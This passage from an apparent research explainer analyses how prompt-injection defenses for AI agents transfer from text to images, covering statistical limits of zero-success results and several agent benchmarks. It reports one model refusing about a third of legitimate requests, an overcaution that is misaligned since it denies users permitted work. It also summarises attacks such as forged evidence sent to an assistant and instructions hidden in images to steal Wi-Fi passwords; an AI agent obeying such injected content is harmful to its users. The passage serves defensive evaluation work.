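This reversal would matter to a developer considering Pictionary, because two measures that each help on their own can work against each other. Without the defense, turning documents into pictures would cut the share of attacks that succeed from 80% to 40%. With the defense already in place, it would raise that share from 8% to 20%.

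Suppose the defended model could read only 80 of the 100 injected images, and no attack succeeded through an image it couldn't read. The 20 successful attacks then give a success rate of 25% among readable images. If the original model could read the same 80 images, its rate among them was 40 out of 80, or 50%, so the relative reduction is still half. If the original model could read all 100, the rate among readable images fell only from 40% to 25%, a relative reduction of 37.5%. In that case, part of the apparent protection came from the defended model's poorer reading.

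Testing 100 cases per channel also leaves the results uncertain. If the cases are independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference between the defended rates of 8% and 20% runs from about 3 to 21 percentage points. The researchers could be fairly confident that images had become the more dangerous channel, but they could not say precisely by how much.

### What a result of zero means

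A rate of 0% leaves uncertainty too. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

An attacker who failed in all 100 cases could still succeed in up to about 3% of similar cases. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a success, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

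The original Repeat-After-Me tests used 100 documents for each goal. If Chen and colleagues used the same number to test SecPO, each result of zero successful attacks on documents is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The 1,600 attempts at each document don't lower this limit, because repeated attacks on the same document don't increase the number of different documents tested. The limit also applies only to that attacker, and a better one might succeed more often.

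The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but benchmarks often combine a few tasks with a few attacker goals. In an extreme case, 100 tests might consist of ten tasks with ten variants each, with every variant of a task giving the same result. There would then be only ten independent cases, and the true success rate could be as high as about 26% even if no attack succeeded in the tests.

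The 108 cases in *MobileInject* reuse nine user tasks, so many of the cases are similar. The attack success rate was 83.3% without a prompt that made the model reason about safety and 70.4% with it. The confidence interval that accounts for the similarity between cases runs from a fall of 33.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.7, so the prompt may not have helped.

A full matched test with 300 cases, four channels, three versions of the model and up to 800 attempts per case could take 2.88 million runs of the agent. A smaller test with 100 cases, only text and images, only the original and text-trained models, and the same limit on attempts would take at most 320,000. It couldn't establish very low attack success rates, but it could detect a large failure of the defense to carry over from text to images.

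### What current benchmarks can show

None of the main agent benchmarks meets all of these conditions as published. Some could still provide part of the answer.

MMA-SafetyBench, by Wang and colleagues, is the most focused on images. It has 1,083 cases, all with fixed attacks. It also tested the nine models without attacks, and their average success rate was 84.0%. It separately recorded cases in which the attack derailed the model without achieving the attacker's exact goal. On desktop tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose the attacker's target 42.6% of the time, or 79.0% when these other cases are included.

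The benchmark covers websites, desktops and phones, and counts an attack as successful if the model predicts a click inside the attacker's button. It doesn't carry out the click, so it can't show whether harm would follow. Researchers could run it on a model before and after training against text prompt injection to see whether image attacks became less successful. But the benchmark has no matching text attacks, so they couldn't tell whether the reduction was as large as for text attacks.

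*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same scenarios with and without images and other supporting material. In each scenario, a simulated fraudster messages a personal assistant, for example posing as the user's wife and asking it to pay for a family trip. The fraudster can support the story with forged photographs, documents, videos, websites and apps. The researchers ran 86 scenarios both ways on seven models, giving 602 pairs of runs.

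| Model | Attack success without the material | Attack success with the material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 18.6% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 22.1% | 39.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 25.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 40.7% | 54.7% |
| All models | 19.9% | 29.2% |

With the extra material, attacks succeeded more often on six of the seven models, although the increase on Kimi K3 was only about one case in 86. This happened even though the models used their tools to check more of the claims they could verify (65.1% compared with 54.7%).

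The researchers removed the material instead of restating it in words, so the comparison doesn't show that images are more dangerous than text. A forged receipt is evidence as well as an image, and a typed copy might have been just as persuasive. Many runs also included documents or websites, so the result isn't specific to pictures. A third condition, with the same receipt, brochure or notice as plain text, would separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of its form.

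The attacks also differ from most prompt injections because the assistant's job includes answering messages and sometimes acting on them. Some models were secure partly because they refused too many requests. Across the full benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 7.1% of the time, but in a separate test the model refused 32.1% of legitimate requests.

WASP tests prompt injection on interactive websites. According to Wang and colleagues, it separates partial progress toward the attacker's goal from full completion, which helps distinguish an agent that resists from one that obeys but can't finish. To test transfer, researchers would have to show agents the same page once as a screenshot and once as text. If an agent receives both together, researchers can't tell from its score which channel the attack came through. VPI-Bench's browser tests have the same problem.

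DTaP-Bench, the test set from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform*, is much broader. It has 1,998 indirect attacks in 14 areas, from email to medical services. Software checks whether the harmful action took place. The test set also includes 2,806 harmless tasks to measure utility. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to develop each attack against an agent running on a model such as GPT-5.1. The attacks then stayed fixed, so results for any other agent show how well attacks transfer between models, not how that agent would fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

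DTaP-Bench's main results are grouped by area and agent, not by text and image, so readers can learn little from an overall score about image attacks such as the one that hides written instructions in a picture to steal a Windows computer's saved Wi-Fi passwords. SecPO's 7.6% on the benchmark is even less informative about attacks of this kind, because Chen and colleagues left out the Windows and macOS areas.

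AgentDojo may be the easiest of these benchmarks to turn into a matched test. It checks the user's task and the attacker's goal separately. Its attacks appear in text from tools such as email and banking software, so by itself it can show only how well a defense works in text. Zhang and colleagues added an image condition by rendering the same tool outputs as images, which kept the task, goal and message role the same.

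In their version of the benchmark, the defender's program chose the page layout. To represent a real scan or screenshot, the benchmark would have to let the attacker design the image. Researchers could then run it on the published Qwen model with and without SecPO's training, search separately for text and image attacks, and compare the relative reductions in attack success.
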